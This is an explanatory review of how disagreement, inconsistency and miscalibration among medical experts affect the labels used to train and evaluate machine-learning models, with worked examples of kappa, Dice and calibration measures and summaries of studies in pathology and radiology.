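# The reliability of expert feedback for machine-learning models when experts disagree or are miscalibrated

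## How do models learn from experts' answers, and how can those answers be unreliable?

Many machine-learning systems depend on human experts' answers. Radiologists mark which scans show a tumour, intensive-care doctors grade how ill a patient is, and specialists judge which of two computer-written texts is better. Developers use such answers to train and evaluate models, and some systems still rely on an expert after deployment. Most of the methods treat the expert's answer as the truth, but experts make mistakes, disagree with their colleagues, contradict their own earlier answers and misjudge how often they are right.

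A hospital might use a model that reads chest X-rays, gives its own answer for some and sends the rest to a radiologist. To build it, developers collect images with labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Supervised learning then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* that classical supervised learning assumes every label is correct.

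Radiologists' time is expensive, so developers may let the system choose which images they label. This is called active learning, and Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) describe it as a loop in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*. The model trains on the labels it has, a selection rule picks new images from an unlabelled pool (often those the model is least sure about), and an expert labels them. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. Query-based learning is a broader term for any system that chooses which cases to show an expert and uses the answers, whether as training labels or in some other way.

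Learning to defer trains the system in a separate skill, deciding for each image whether to answer or pass it to the radiologist. The ideal rule, set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), is to defer when the radiologist is at least as likely as the model to be right about the image. If the model is 80% sure that an image is clear, it should defer to a radiologist who is right on 90% of such images but not to one who is right on 70%.

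*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested systems that choose when to defer to a human, using real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Earlier work on medical images had mostly simulated the human. Across fourteen findings, the model alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%. A system that chose between the two was also right 92.0% of the time. When the researchers added a third option, a radiologist who also sees the model's output, the best version reached 97.5% and sent about 38% of cases to a human. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled the readings into one composite expert. The study therefore doesn't show how the system would perform with any single radiologist.

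An expert can also give feedback by comparing answers. For example, a radiologist reads two draft reports on the same X-ray and says which is better, and the model is trained to produce drafts like the preferred one. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony says that relative judgments tend to vary less than absolute ones, because two people may mean different things by a "four" on a rating scale. Comparisons remove the scale, but two radiologists can still prefer different drafts.

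Computer scientists often call the expert in these schemes an oracle. According to Gruber and colleagues, the term usually implies that each case has one true label, that the oracle supplies it without noise, and that every case is equally hard or costly to label. The mathematics of deferral allows the expert to be wrong, but Mou and colleagues note that most deferral systems still treat the expert's reliability as fixed over time.

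### Four separate faults

An error is an answer that does not match the truth. Experts disagree when they give different answers to the same case. An expert is inconsistent when they answer the same case differently on different occasions. Experts are miscalibrated when how sure they say they are does not match how often they are right. A project that measures only one of these problems can easily miss the others.

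Errors are easiest to overlook when experts agree. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) gives the example of three doctors who each outline a tumour before radiotherapy and all leave out the same part, so their outlines match but are wrong. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) paid ten online workers to sort 3,000 news articles into four topics. No worker chose the benchmark's topic for 89 of the articles, so a majority vote would not have recovered it. These were crowd workers rather than experts, they may not all have chosen the same wrong topic, and the benchmark itself may be wrong in some cases.

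When a question has a single right answer, disagreement implies that at least one expert is wrong, but not that either is inconsistent. Suppose one radiologist reports pneumonia whenever it seems at least 30% likely, and another does so only at 60% or above. They will disagree on every image they both place between those thresholds, yet each may give the same answers a month later. Conversely, two radiologists who both become stricter in the afternoon may agree with each other at every session while contradicting their own morning answers.

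Some questions have no single right answer, so experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. Gruber and colleagues use the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labels that come from ambiguity or subjectivity, and they warn that any set of conflicting labels may include both this variation and mistakes.

An expert's calibration is separate from their accuracy. A radiologist who is right on 95 of 100 images but reports 70% confidence each time is accurate but underconfident. Another who is right on 60 and reports 60% confidence each time makes many errors but is perfectly calibrated.

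### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two readers give the same answer. Take 100 chest X-rays that readers A and B each call positive or negative for some finding:

| | B positive | B negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| A negative | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 10 + 75 = 85 images, a raw agreement of 85%. Much of that agreement would arise even if neither reader looked at the images. If A and B randomly called 18% and 17% of images positive, respectively, both would say "positive" on 0.18 × 0.17, or about 3%, of images and "negative" on 0.82 × 0.83, or about 68%. Chance agreement is therefore about 71%.

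Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the readers have filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Kappa can differ greatly for the same raw agreement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces. They also agree on 85%, but one calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is only 52% and kappa is 0.69. If A and B had instead agreed on 1 positive image and 84 negative ones, with the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement would rise to 84% and kappa would fall to about 0.04.

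Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, conclude from it that readers can compare kappas between studies only in broad terms. The verbal grades that often accompany kappa are also hard to compare. Sylolypavan and colleagues use one published scale for pairs of raters and another for groups, so they describe a kappa of 0.587 as "weak" and one of 0.579 as "moderate".

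Reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately is helpful, and Vanbelle and colleagues recommend it when the finding is rare. Dividing A and B's 10 shared positives by their average number of positive calls (17.5) gives 57% agreement on positives. The same calculation for negatives gives 91%, so the two readers agree well on which images are clear but much less on which show the finding.

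Studies with more readers or other types of answers need other measures. Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to more than two readers who sort cases into unordered categories, with the same number of readers on every case. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of readers and any type of scale, even when some answers are missing. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits scores and measurements, such as a tumour's diameter, and is roughly the share of their variation that comes from real differences between cases. Its several versions give different results, so researchers have to report which one they used. All of these measures compare readers with one another, so the three doctors who missed the same part of a tumour would score well on any of them.

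### Confidence and accuracy

Calibration is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. A calibrated doctor is correct on 60% of the diagnoses they give with 60% confidence. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, reviewed 77 studies and found several ways of measuring calibration, two of which matter most here. The first is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. The second is resolution, which is how much higher confidence is when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

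Suppose a radiologist claims 90% confidence on 50 images and gets 40 right, then claims 70% on another 50 and gets 30 right. Mean confidence is 80% and accuracy is 70%, so the radiologist is overconfident by 10 points. Confidence averages about 81% on the correct answers and 77% on the wrong ones, and this difference, called resolution, is roughly 5 points. The radiologist's confidence therefore helps only a little in deciding which answers to check.

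Someone who says "70%" about every image and is right on 70% of them has no gap but also no resolution, so that confidence would not help a system find doubtful answers. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out to give a zero gap. If a reader claims 90% confidence on half the images and 50% on the rest, but is right on 70% in each half, the average gap is zero even though the reader is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second. The studies in the review report both overconfidence and underconfidence.

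### How errors fall across cases

When experts' answers serve as training labels, their errors become label noise, meaning differences between the labels a model receives and the true labels. Both the amount and the pattern of this noise matter.

Random noise, also called symmetric noise, flips every label with the same probability. With class-dependent noise, that probability depends on the true answer. For example, a reader might miss 30% of pneumonias but wrongly report pneumonia on only 5% of images without it. With case-dependent noise, the probability also depends on the individual image. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one.

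For a yes-or-no question, Zhu and colleagues connect the noisy labels to the truth with a short formula. Write m for the share of true positives that the expert misses and f for the share of true negatives that the expert wrongly calls positive. Then:

chance of a positive label = (1 − m − f) × chance of a true positive + f

If an image is so ambiguous that pneumonia is exactly 50% likely, random noise with a 20% flip rate leaves the chance of a positive label at 50%, because the miss rate m and the over-call rate f are both 0.2. With the reader who misses 30% of pneumonia cases and over-calls 5% of clear images, the chance drops to 37.5%. This lean towards "clear" is a systematic error, and adding more readers with the same habit does not average it away. Under case-dependent noise, m and f change from image to image, so a single pair of error rates no longer describes the expert.

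Experts' label noise mostly depends on the case, and this kind of noise is also the hardest to simulate. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, note that a common way to simulate it picks the direction of the errors at random, so the results may not resemble the errors human experts make. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study a version in which errors become more frequent near the decision boundary, the line between the two classes. The expert in their model may also decline to answer, and does so more often near that line.

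### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Label noise is defined by comparing answers with the truth. A second scheme, from the 2021 book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, sorts the variation among experts by its source. The book uses "noise" more narrowly, to mean unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical, and distinguishes it from bias, the average error. As Wahid and colleagues summarise it, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, and noise squared equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared.

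Level noise comes from differences between experts' averages, as when one oncologist generally draws larger tumour outlines than another. Pattern noise comes from experts reacting differently to particular cases. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from temporary circumstances such as fatigue or time pressure.

To separate them, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, lay the judgments out in a table with a row for each judge and a column for each case. Two readers measuring two lung nodules are enough to show how it works:

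| | Nodule 1 | Nodule 2 | Reader's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 10 mm | 20 mm | 15 mm |
| Reader B | 14 mm | 20 mm | 17 mm |
| True size | 14 mm | 22 mm | 18 mm |

The readers' means are 1 mm above and below the overall mean of 16 mm, so level noise is 1 mm. B's measurements are 2 mm larger than A's on average, but 4 mm larger on the first nodule and no larger on the second, so each measurement is 1 mm away from what the averages predict. Pattern noise is therefore also 1 mm, and total noise squared is 1 + 1 = 2. The average measurement is 2 mm below the true average, so bias squared is 4. Total noise squared and bias squared add up to 6, which is the mean of the four squared errors (16, 4, 0 and 4). In a case like this, averaging the two readers' measurements would remove much of the noise but none of the bias.

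A table with one reading per cell cannot isolate occasion noise, which shows up as inconsistency when a reader unknowingly sees the same image twice. Indirect signs of it appear in a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, cited by Mou and colleagues. The share of cancer-free cases correctly called clear fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

### Why labels vary

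Sylolypavan and colleagues trace varying labels to four main sources:

- **Missing information.** The image is poor, or the labelling instructions are unclear.
- **Lack of expertise.** The person does not know enough to answer reliably.
- **Slips.** A competent expert overlooks something or enters the wrong answer.
- **Differences of judgment.** Experts weigh the same evidence differently, or bring different biases to it.

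The remedy for disagreement between experts depends on its cause. A sharper scan or clearer instructions can supply missing information, and a second look catches many slips. These remedies do little about differences of judgment, which can persist among highly qualified people who have the same facts. In Sylolypavan and colleagues' own study, eleven intensive-care consultants from one Glasgow hospital graded the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale of severity, using six familiar measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The consultants were experienced and understood the task well, so the researchers attributed most of the variation in their grades to judgment, bias and noise rather than to ignorance or poor instructions.

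## How much do medical experts disagree about the same image?

Specialists nearly always agree on some diagnoses and split almost evenly on others. For instance, pathologists reading breast biopsies recognise most cancers that have grown into the surrounding tissue, but they often disagree about samples whose cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. A study's overall disagreement rate therefore depends heavily on which images the researchers chose.

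### Breast biopsies and skin lesions

In the B-Path study of 2015, 115 pathologists from eight US states read slides from 240 breast biopsies. Each pathologist read 60 cases, one slide per case, and sorted them into four categories. To set the reference standard, three experienced breast pathologists had read all 240 cases separately and then met to settle the ones on which they differed. The participants gave the panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings, but the rate varied widely between categories:

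| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

The three panel members also disagreed at first on some cases, giving the same diagnosis on 180 of the 240. Their separate answers matched the eventual consensus 90.3% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia, but these rates are inflated because the members' own answers shaped the consensus. The researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did, so a participant who disagreed with the panel was not necessarily wrong.

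Two participants could agree with each other less often than either agreed with the panel. If pathologists split 35%, 48% and 17% between "less severe", "atypia" and "more severe" on every atypia slide, two picked at random would give the same answer on about 0.35² + 0.48² + 0.17² = 38% of these slides, while each would agree with the panel on 48%. The true figure for two pathologists is probably higher than 38%, because some slides are easier and most readers give the same answer on them.

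*Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* used samples deliberately chosen to be relatively difficult, which may have inflated the error rate, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but accounts for only 4–10% of biopsies in practice. Joann Elmore and colleagues later combined the B-Path results with the mix of diagnoses among US women aged 50 to 59. They estimated that pathologists would disagree on about 8% of single-slide readings, according to The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists. Estimated agreement was 97.1% when the diagnosis was benign without atypia.

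*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) tested experts on a more ordinary set of cases, 792 consecutive suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. Eight outside pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience classified a slide from each lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (confined to the top layer of the skin), a naevus (a mole) or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. For the remaining 72 lesions, the researchers used the most experienced pathologist's answer as the label.

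Eight readers can often fail to be unanimous even when each is fairly consistent. If each independently gave the usual answer 92.5% of the time, all eight would do so on only about 54% of lesions (0.925⁸). Comparing diagnoses is more informative. The panel was unanimous on 238 of 373 naevi but on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas. Among invasive melanomas, it failed to reach a majority on 34 of the 103 that were at most 1 mm thick, compared with 3 of the 96 thicker ones. Skin-cancer screening mostly finds thin melanomas, so a model built for screening would depend on labels for the melanomas that are hardest to diagnose.

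### Chest and bone X-rays

MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are large public collections of chest X-rays that researchers use to train models. Software produced most of their labels by searching radiologists' written reports for findings. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists accepted or rejected each label and suggested a replacement for those they rejected.

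One radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it on 24 of the MIMIC-CXR images (20.0%) and 23 of the CheXpert images (19.2%). In 40 of these 47 cases, one saw the labelled finding while the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make it out. These rates are rough because the paper's counts are not fully consistent. In MIMIC-CXR, one radiologist rejected 58 labels and the other 49, and at least one of them rejected the label on 71 images. That means only one of them rejected it on 35 images, not 24. The same calculation for CheXpert gives 19, not 23.

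The format of the check may also have hidden some disagreement. Two radiologists who both rejected "pneumonia" counted as agreeing, even if one thought the image showed fluid around the lung and the other thought it was normal. Both also started from a proposed answer, which may have made their judgments more similar.

Each radiologist accepted only 49–59% of the labels, but software errors explain much of the disagreement. The original report supported the radiologists' objection for 64 of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one of them rejected the label. For example, the software labelled some patients as having pneumonia when the report had ruled it out.

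*Can metaphyseal variations in the distal femurs and proximal tibias be distinguished* (Karmazyn, Newman and colleagues, 2025) examines classic metaphyseal lesions, which are small fractures near the growing ends of infants' bones. These fractures strongly suggest child abuse, but they are hard to recognise because they can resemble normal variations in growth. Missing one may return a child to a violent home, and mistaking normal growth for a fracture may separate a child from a safe home.

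Four paediatric radiologists and four emergency radiologists who mainly treat adults read knee X-rays from 66 children. Two senior paediatric radiologists, who knew each child's history and later scans, had already agreed that 44 had fractures and 22 had normal variations. Kappa between pairs of readers averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. Overall, the readers identified 74.9% of the fractures and correctly cleared 90.9% of the normal variations, so they missed fractures more often than they raised false alarms.

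Several choices in the study raised these figures. The researchers counted only answers that readers gave with moderate or high confidence, which left out about 18% of the readings. They also excluded eight children on whom the two senior radiologists could not agree. But the task was harder than usual because readers saw only the knees and knew nothing about the child's history.

### Outlines

Some models learn to trace a tumour or mole rather than name it, and their training labels are outlines drawn on the image. Two experts' outlines are almost never identical, so researchers usually measure how much they overlap. The Dice score is twice the area that both outlines include, divided by the sum of their two areas:

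Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of first outline + area of second outline)

If one dermatologist marks 100 pixels, another marks 80, and 72 pixels fall inside both outlines, the Dice score is (2 × 72) / (100 + 80) = 0.8. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap. Unlike kappa, Dice does not correct for chance agreement.

*IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) describes a public collection of 14,967 close-up images of skin lesions, of which 2,394 have two to five outlines each. Of the sixteen people who drew the outlines, twelve had medical degrees, including nine certified dermatologists, and the others had advanced science degrees. The median Dice score between two outlines of the same lesion was 0.86, but a minority of very poor matches pulled the average down to 0.78. The average score was below 0.5 on 236 images, and 23 images had outlines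 that did not overlap at all.

Some of this variation comes from how the outlines were made rather than from the annotators' judgment. Some annotators traced the border by hand, some clicked inside the lesion and let software expand the selection, and others only approved an outline that software had produced. Outlines made by clicking matched one another much better than they matched the rest.

Disagreement about a skin lesion's border can be related to whether the lesion is malignant. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, by Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, reports an average Dice score of 0.791 for benign lesions and 0.753 for malignant ones. This is probably because malignant lesions more often have ragged or faint borders, which are hard to trace and which doctors already treat as warning signs. The gap is statistically significant but small.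 Scores within each group typically varied by about 0.22, nearly six times the difference between the averages, so a low score is weak evidence that any one lesion is cancerous.

The same researchers trained models to predict the Dice score from the image alone, and the best was off by 0.108 on average. Most scores lie near the top of the scale, so even a constant guess would often be close. Still, models that learned to predict agreement along with the diagnosis diagnosed lesions more accurately, which suggests that the disagreement contained some usable information that averaging the outlines into a single "correct" border would have discarded.

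### What predicts disagreement

Across these studies, experts disagree most about cases near the boundary between two diagnoses. Disease often changes gradually, but readers have to pick a category. Middle categories such as atypia also have a neighbour on each side, so a reader who disagrees can choose either a milder or a more severe one. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, a review, cites a study in which participants agreed on only 50% of cases between severely abnormal naevi and the thinnest melanomas, but agreed much more often on clearly benign or malignant cases.

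Some of these boundaries may have no exact location. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses plasma cells, the bone-marrow cells that doctors count to diagnose the blood cancer myeloma. These cells range in appearance from normal to highly abnormal. Gitau argues that when two specialists classify a borderline cell differently, neither is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a standard that nobody has fully written down. The essay offers no new data, and its argument suits atypia better than fractures, because an infant's bone either broke or did not, even if the X-ray cannot settle the question.

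Experts also disagree about faint findings because one reader sees them and another does not. In Rafferty and Rajan's check, the two radiologists disagreed most often about pneumonia, air around the lung and fluid around the lung, all of which can be subtle on a frontal X-ray. The same gap between two outlines also lowers the Dice score more when the finding is small. If two experts draw circles with the same centre and edges 5 pixels apart, the score is about 0.90 when the radii are 50 and 45 pixels, but 0.40 when they are 10 and 5.

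Experts who see the same features may still have different thresholds for naming a disease. The eight pathologists in Haggenmüller and colleagues' study all read the same slides, but the share they called non-invasive melanoma ranged from 4.7% to 18.6%. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ among an international group*, nine breast pathologists graded 425 DCIS slides as low, intermediate or high. Some tended towards lower grades and others towards higher ones, a kind of variation that the book *Noise* calls level noise.

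Similar differences appear in routine work. *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* used Dutch pathology reports and found that one pathologist gave the intermediate grade to 15.4% of cases, while a colleague in the same laboratory gave it to 76.9%. These pathologists had graded different patients, and some in the study had graded as few as ten, so chance and the mix of cases explain part of the gap. Thresholds can also shift over time. The melanoma review describes pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital who re-read 20-year-old cases without seeing the original diagnosis. They classified about a third of the lesions once called abnormal naevi as melanomas.

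Training affects both how accurately experts read an image and where they set the threshold for a diagnosis. In Karmazyn and colleagues' study, the paediatric radiologists were right more often than the emergency radiologists (83.6% against 74.8%) and agreed more with one another (average kappa 0.65 against 0.55). Experience had a modest effect in B-Path, where pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, compared with 80% for those who read at least twenty. According to the melanoma review, pathologists who specialise in skin were more likely than general surgical pathologists to call a borderline lesion a thin melanoma. Nobody can say which group was closer to the truth without knowing how the lesions would have behaved.

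Missing information may cause some of the disagreement, but these studies cannot show how much. The melanoma panel had each patient's age, skin type and history but no photographs of the lesion and no special stains. The researchers did not compare the same readers with and without the extra material. One hospital's original diagnoses differed from the panel's in only 5.7% of cases, against 17–19% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. That hospital routinely uses special stains, often scans unclear lesions before surgery and requires two people to confirm a melanoma. Any of these practices, or an easier mix of patients, could explain the difference.

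### Comparing kappas between studies

Kappas are a poor way to rank medical tasks because they depend on much more than how well the readers agree. A third melanoma-related study shows how much the choice of cases can matter. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists at a referral centre re-read 121 lesions that other pathologists had already diagnosed.

| Study | Kappa | Readers compared | Cases |
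|---|---|---|---|
| Haggenmüller and colleagues | 0.70 | Eight experts with one another | 792 consecutive suspicious lesions |
| Karmazyn and colleagues | 0.61 | Pairs among eight radiologists, confident answers only | 66 children, without those on whom the reference radiologists disagreed |
| *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* | 0.48 | Outside pathologists with a referral centre | 121 lesions from a melanoma unit that selects cases needing further study |

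The referral centre's figure of 0.48 may be lower than the German study's 0.70 because doctors tend to refer the cases they find difficult, and because the centre's specialists were compared with less specialised pathologists. The gap is therefore not evidence that those specialists were less reliable than the German panel. Some researchers select difficult cases even more strictly. For *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, thirteen British and Irish experts read ten breast biopsies chosen partly because local pathologists had already disagreed on them. A low kappa on such cases would be weak evidence of how much pathologists disagree about routine biopsies.

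The kappa paradox can appear even within one study. The melanoma panel's kappa was 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma and 0.74 for naevi. If the final labels roughly reflect how often the pathologists used each category, these values imply that two panel members would disagree about whether a lesion was a non-invasive melanoma on about 10% of slides, and about whether it was a naevus on about 13%. Kappa is lower for non-invasive melanoma because only 9% of lesions received that label. The low value still reflects a real problem, because the panel often disagreed about which lesions belonged in that 9%.

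Readers also have more ways to disagree when they must choose among several similar diagnoses. *Inter-observer reproducibility of classical lobular neoplasia (B3 lesions) in preoperative breast biopsies* cites a study of two closely related breast lesions. When pathologists had to tell the two apart, they classified one correctly 17% of the time and the other 58% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% when the researchers treated the two as one. In the nine-pathologist DCIS study, however, combining the low and intermediate grades reduced the variation only slightly. Merging categories can never lower raw agreement, but it also raises the agreement expected by chance, so kappa may rise or fall.

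### Readers in studies and in practice

A pathologist in a hospital can look at more slides, order another stain or ask a colleague. Participants in B-Path could do none of this, so some of their disagreements would probably have been resolved before a patient received a diagnosis. The participants also knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The researchers could not tell how a test set full of difficult cases had affected the participants' judgment, although 74% of those who answered a follow-up question said they often or always saw such cases in their own work.

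Experts who volunteer for these studies may differ from their colleagues. In the B-Path study, 35% of the eligible pathologists the researchers reached declined to take part. Of the 18 experts invited to join the melanoma panel, 12 began and eight finished. People who complete hundreds of unpaid readings may be unusually careful, or they may hurry towards the end.

The artificial conditions of these studies are less of a drawback for machine learning than for medicine, because people who label training images often work in a similar way, with a single image, little or no patient history and no chance to consult anyone. Experts may therefore disagree more when labeling images than when diagnosing patients in their clinics.

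## Do experts know when they are likely to be wrong?

Wrong labels would do less harm if experts could tell which of their answers were doubtful, because developers could ask for a confidence rating with each label and have a second reader check the unsure ones. Aiyer and colleagues reviewed 77 studies of doctors and found little sign of this ability. Thirty-three of the studies analysed calibration, and in many of these the doctors' confidence did not match their accuracy. Some groups were overconfident, while others, including several groups of trainees, were underconfident.

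In some studies senior doctors were no better calibrated than junior ones, but in others they were better at recognising a complex case and adjusting their confidence. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that confidence depends more on years of practice and how much information a doctor has gathered, while accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and how good the information is. In one study, for instance, doctors were more confident when they had extra details about a patient, even though the details had no diagnostic value.

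Much of this evidence comes from tasks unlike image labelling. Forty-four of the 77 studies used written descriptions of patients, and only 18 had doctors interpret images or recordings such as heart traces. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies.

### Easy and hard cases

Doctors' confidence tends to fall too little when cases get harder. In one online experiment, 118 US general internists worked through two easier and two harder written cases. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right but only 5.8% of the harder ones, while their average confidence fell from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If a rating of 7.2 means 72%, the doctors were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. More confident doctors also asked for fewer further tests, so they had fewer chances to discover their errors.

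Resolution, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, was low in two other studies. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians reported a median confidence of 8 out of 10 both for the 60 cases they solved and for the 51 they did not. In *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy*, rheumatologists put their chance of being right at 61% on average when the true diagnosis was among their top three, and at 55% when it was not. Their top three included it in only 42% of cases, so they were also overconfident.

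In a 2005 experiment, Friedman and colleagues measured confidence by asking doctors and medical students how likely they were to seek help with a diagnosis. According to the Today's Hospitalist article *You think the diagnosis is correct*, confidence and correctness matched in 64% of cases for senior internists, 63% for residents (doctors in specialist training) and 78% for medical students.

The students seem to have known their limits best, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only slightly higher for them (0.35) than for the senior doctors (0.29). These values imply that confidence and correctness would have matched by chance in about 66% of cases for the students and 50% for the senior doctors. The students' figure is probably higher because they were usually wrong and usually unsure. In most of the senior doctors' mismatches, they were right but unsure. In roughly 13%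 of all their cases, however, they were wrong and would not have sought help.

### Certainty phrases in radiology reports

Radiologists rarely give percentages. They write that an X-ray shows "possible" or "likely" pneumonia, so researchers have to work out what probability each phrase stands for. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey of how radiologists understand these phrases and treats each one as a range of probabilities. For example, "consistent with" mostly falls between 90% and 100%, while "may represent" is spread widely around 50%, according to MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* (2025).

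The researchers then compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital with the reports on matching CT scans, which show more detail. If radiologists were calibrated, conditions they called "likely" would appear on CT about as often as the survey's meaning of "likely" implies. Instead, conditions described with high certainty appeared less often than the phrases implied, and those described with low certainty appeared more often.

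Calibration also varied with the condition. Radiologists were generally underconfident about common findings such as atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and overconfident about more ambiguous ones such as infection. Individual radiologists also favoured different words, such as "may" or "likely". A single correction for every radiologist and condition would therefore make some reports worse.

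Wang and colleagues instead calculated which phrases radiologists should swap for each condition. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, they suggested writing "may" in some reports that now use "present" or "likely". The changes reduced the calibration error on reports set aside for testing, but the researchers made the swaps by computer and did not test whether radiologists could adopt them.

Some of the miscalibration may come from the study's method. A radiologist who uses "likely" to mean 60% will look overconfident if most colleagues take it to mean 80%. A language model also extracted the findings and phrases from the reports, and it was slightly less accurate on the CT reports that served as ground truth.

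Hedging was an even weaker guide in *CheXthought* (2026), a large collection of step-by-step written interpretations of chest X-rays. About 61% of the interpretations contained a hedge such as "may" or "cannot exclude". Of all interpretations, 23.0% were worded confidently but disagreed with the original hospital report, and 22.7% were hedged but agreed with it. That works out to agreement with the report in about 42% of the confident interpretations and about 37% of the hedged ones.

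Hedging depended much more on image quality. Readers hedged in 84.1% of their interpretations of poorer images and 44.2% of their interpretations of good ones. The original report is also an interpretation, made earlier, so a confident reader who disagreed with it may have been right. Even so, a developer who kept only the confidently worded interpretations would have increased agreement with the reports only slightly.

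### Why confidence can be high on wrong answers

*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on an existing theory called the self-consistency model. According to the theory, an expert who must choose between two answers, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", notices a few pieces of evidence, called cues, and gives the answer that most of them favour. In a mammogram, the cues might be the edge of a lump, its density and its shape. The expert cannot directly tell whether the cues favour the correct answer, so the expert's confidence depends on how strongly they agree with each other.

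Someone who sees the same image months later may notice different cues and so give a different answer. Suppose an expert samples three cues, and each independently has a probability p of pointing to the right answer. The expert is right if at least two of the three do so:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The chance that two separate readings give different answers is the chance of being right and then wrong, plus the chance of being wrong and then right:

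chance of a changed answer = 2P(1 − P)

The theory sets confidence at 1 minus the square root of the share of cues for the chosen answer times the share against it. Three agreeing cues give a confidence of 1, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.53. Three kinds of case then look like this:

| Chance that a cue points to the right answer | Chance of a right diagnosis | Chance of a changed diagnosis | Average confidence |
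|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 19% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 10% | 19% | 0.77 |

Litvinova and colleagues call cases "kind" when the cues tend to point to the right answer and "wicked" when they tend to point to the wrong one. A harmless scar with the ragged outline of a tumour would be a wicked case. Experts are nearly always wrong on wicked cases, yet they are just as confident and consistent on them as on kind ones.

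Confidence is misleading on wicked cases. In the 80% row, an expert is right 98% of the time when their three cues agree and 80% of the time when the cues split. In the 20% row, the figures are about 2% and 20%, so the less confident answer is more likely to be right. If 80 out of every 100 cases are kind and 20 are wicked in this way, confident answers are right 79% of the time and less confident ones 68%. If half are wicked, confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

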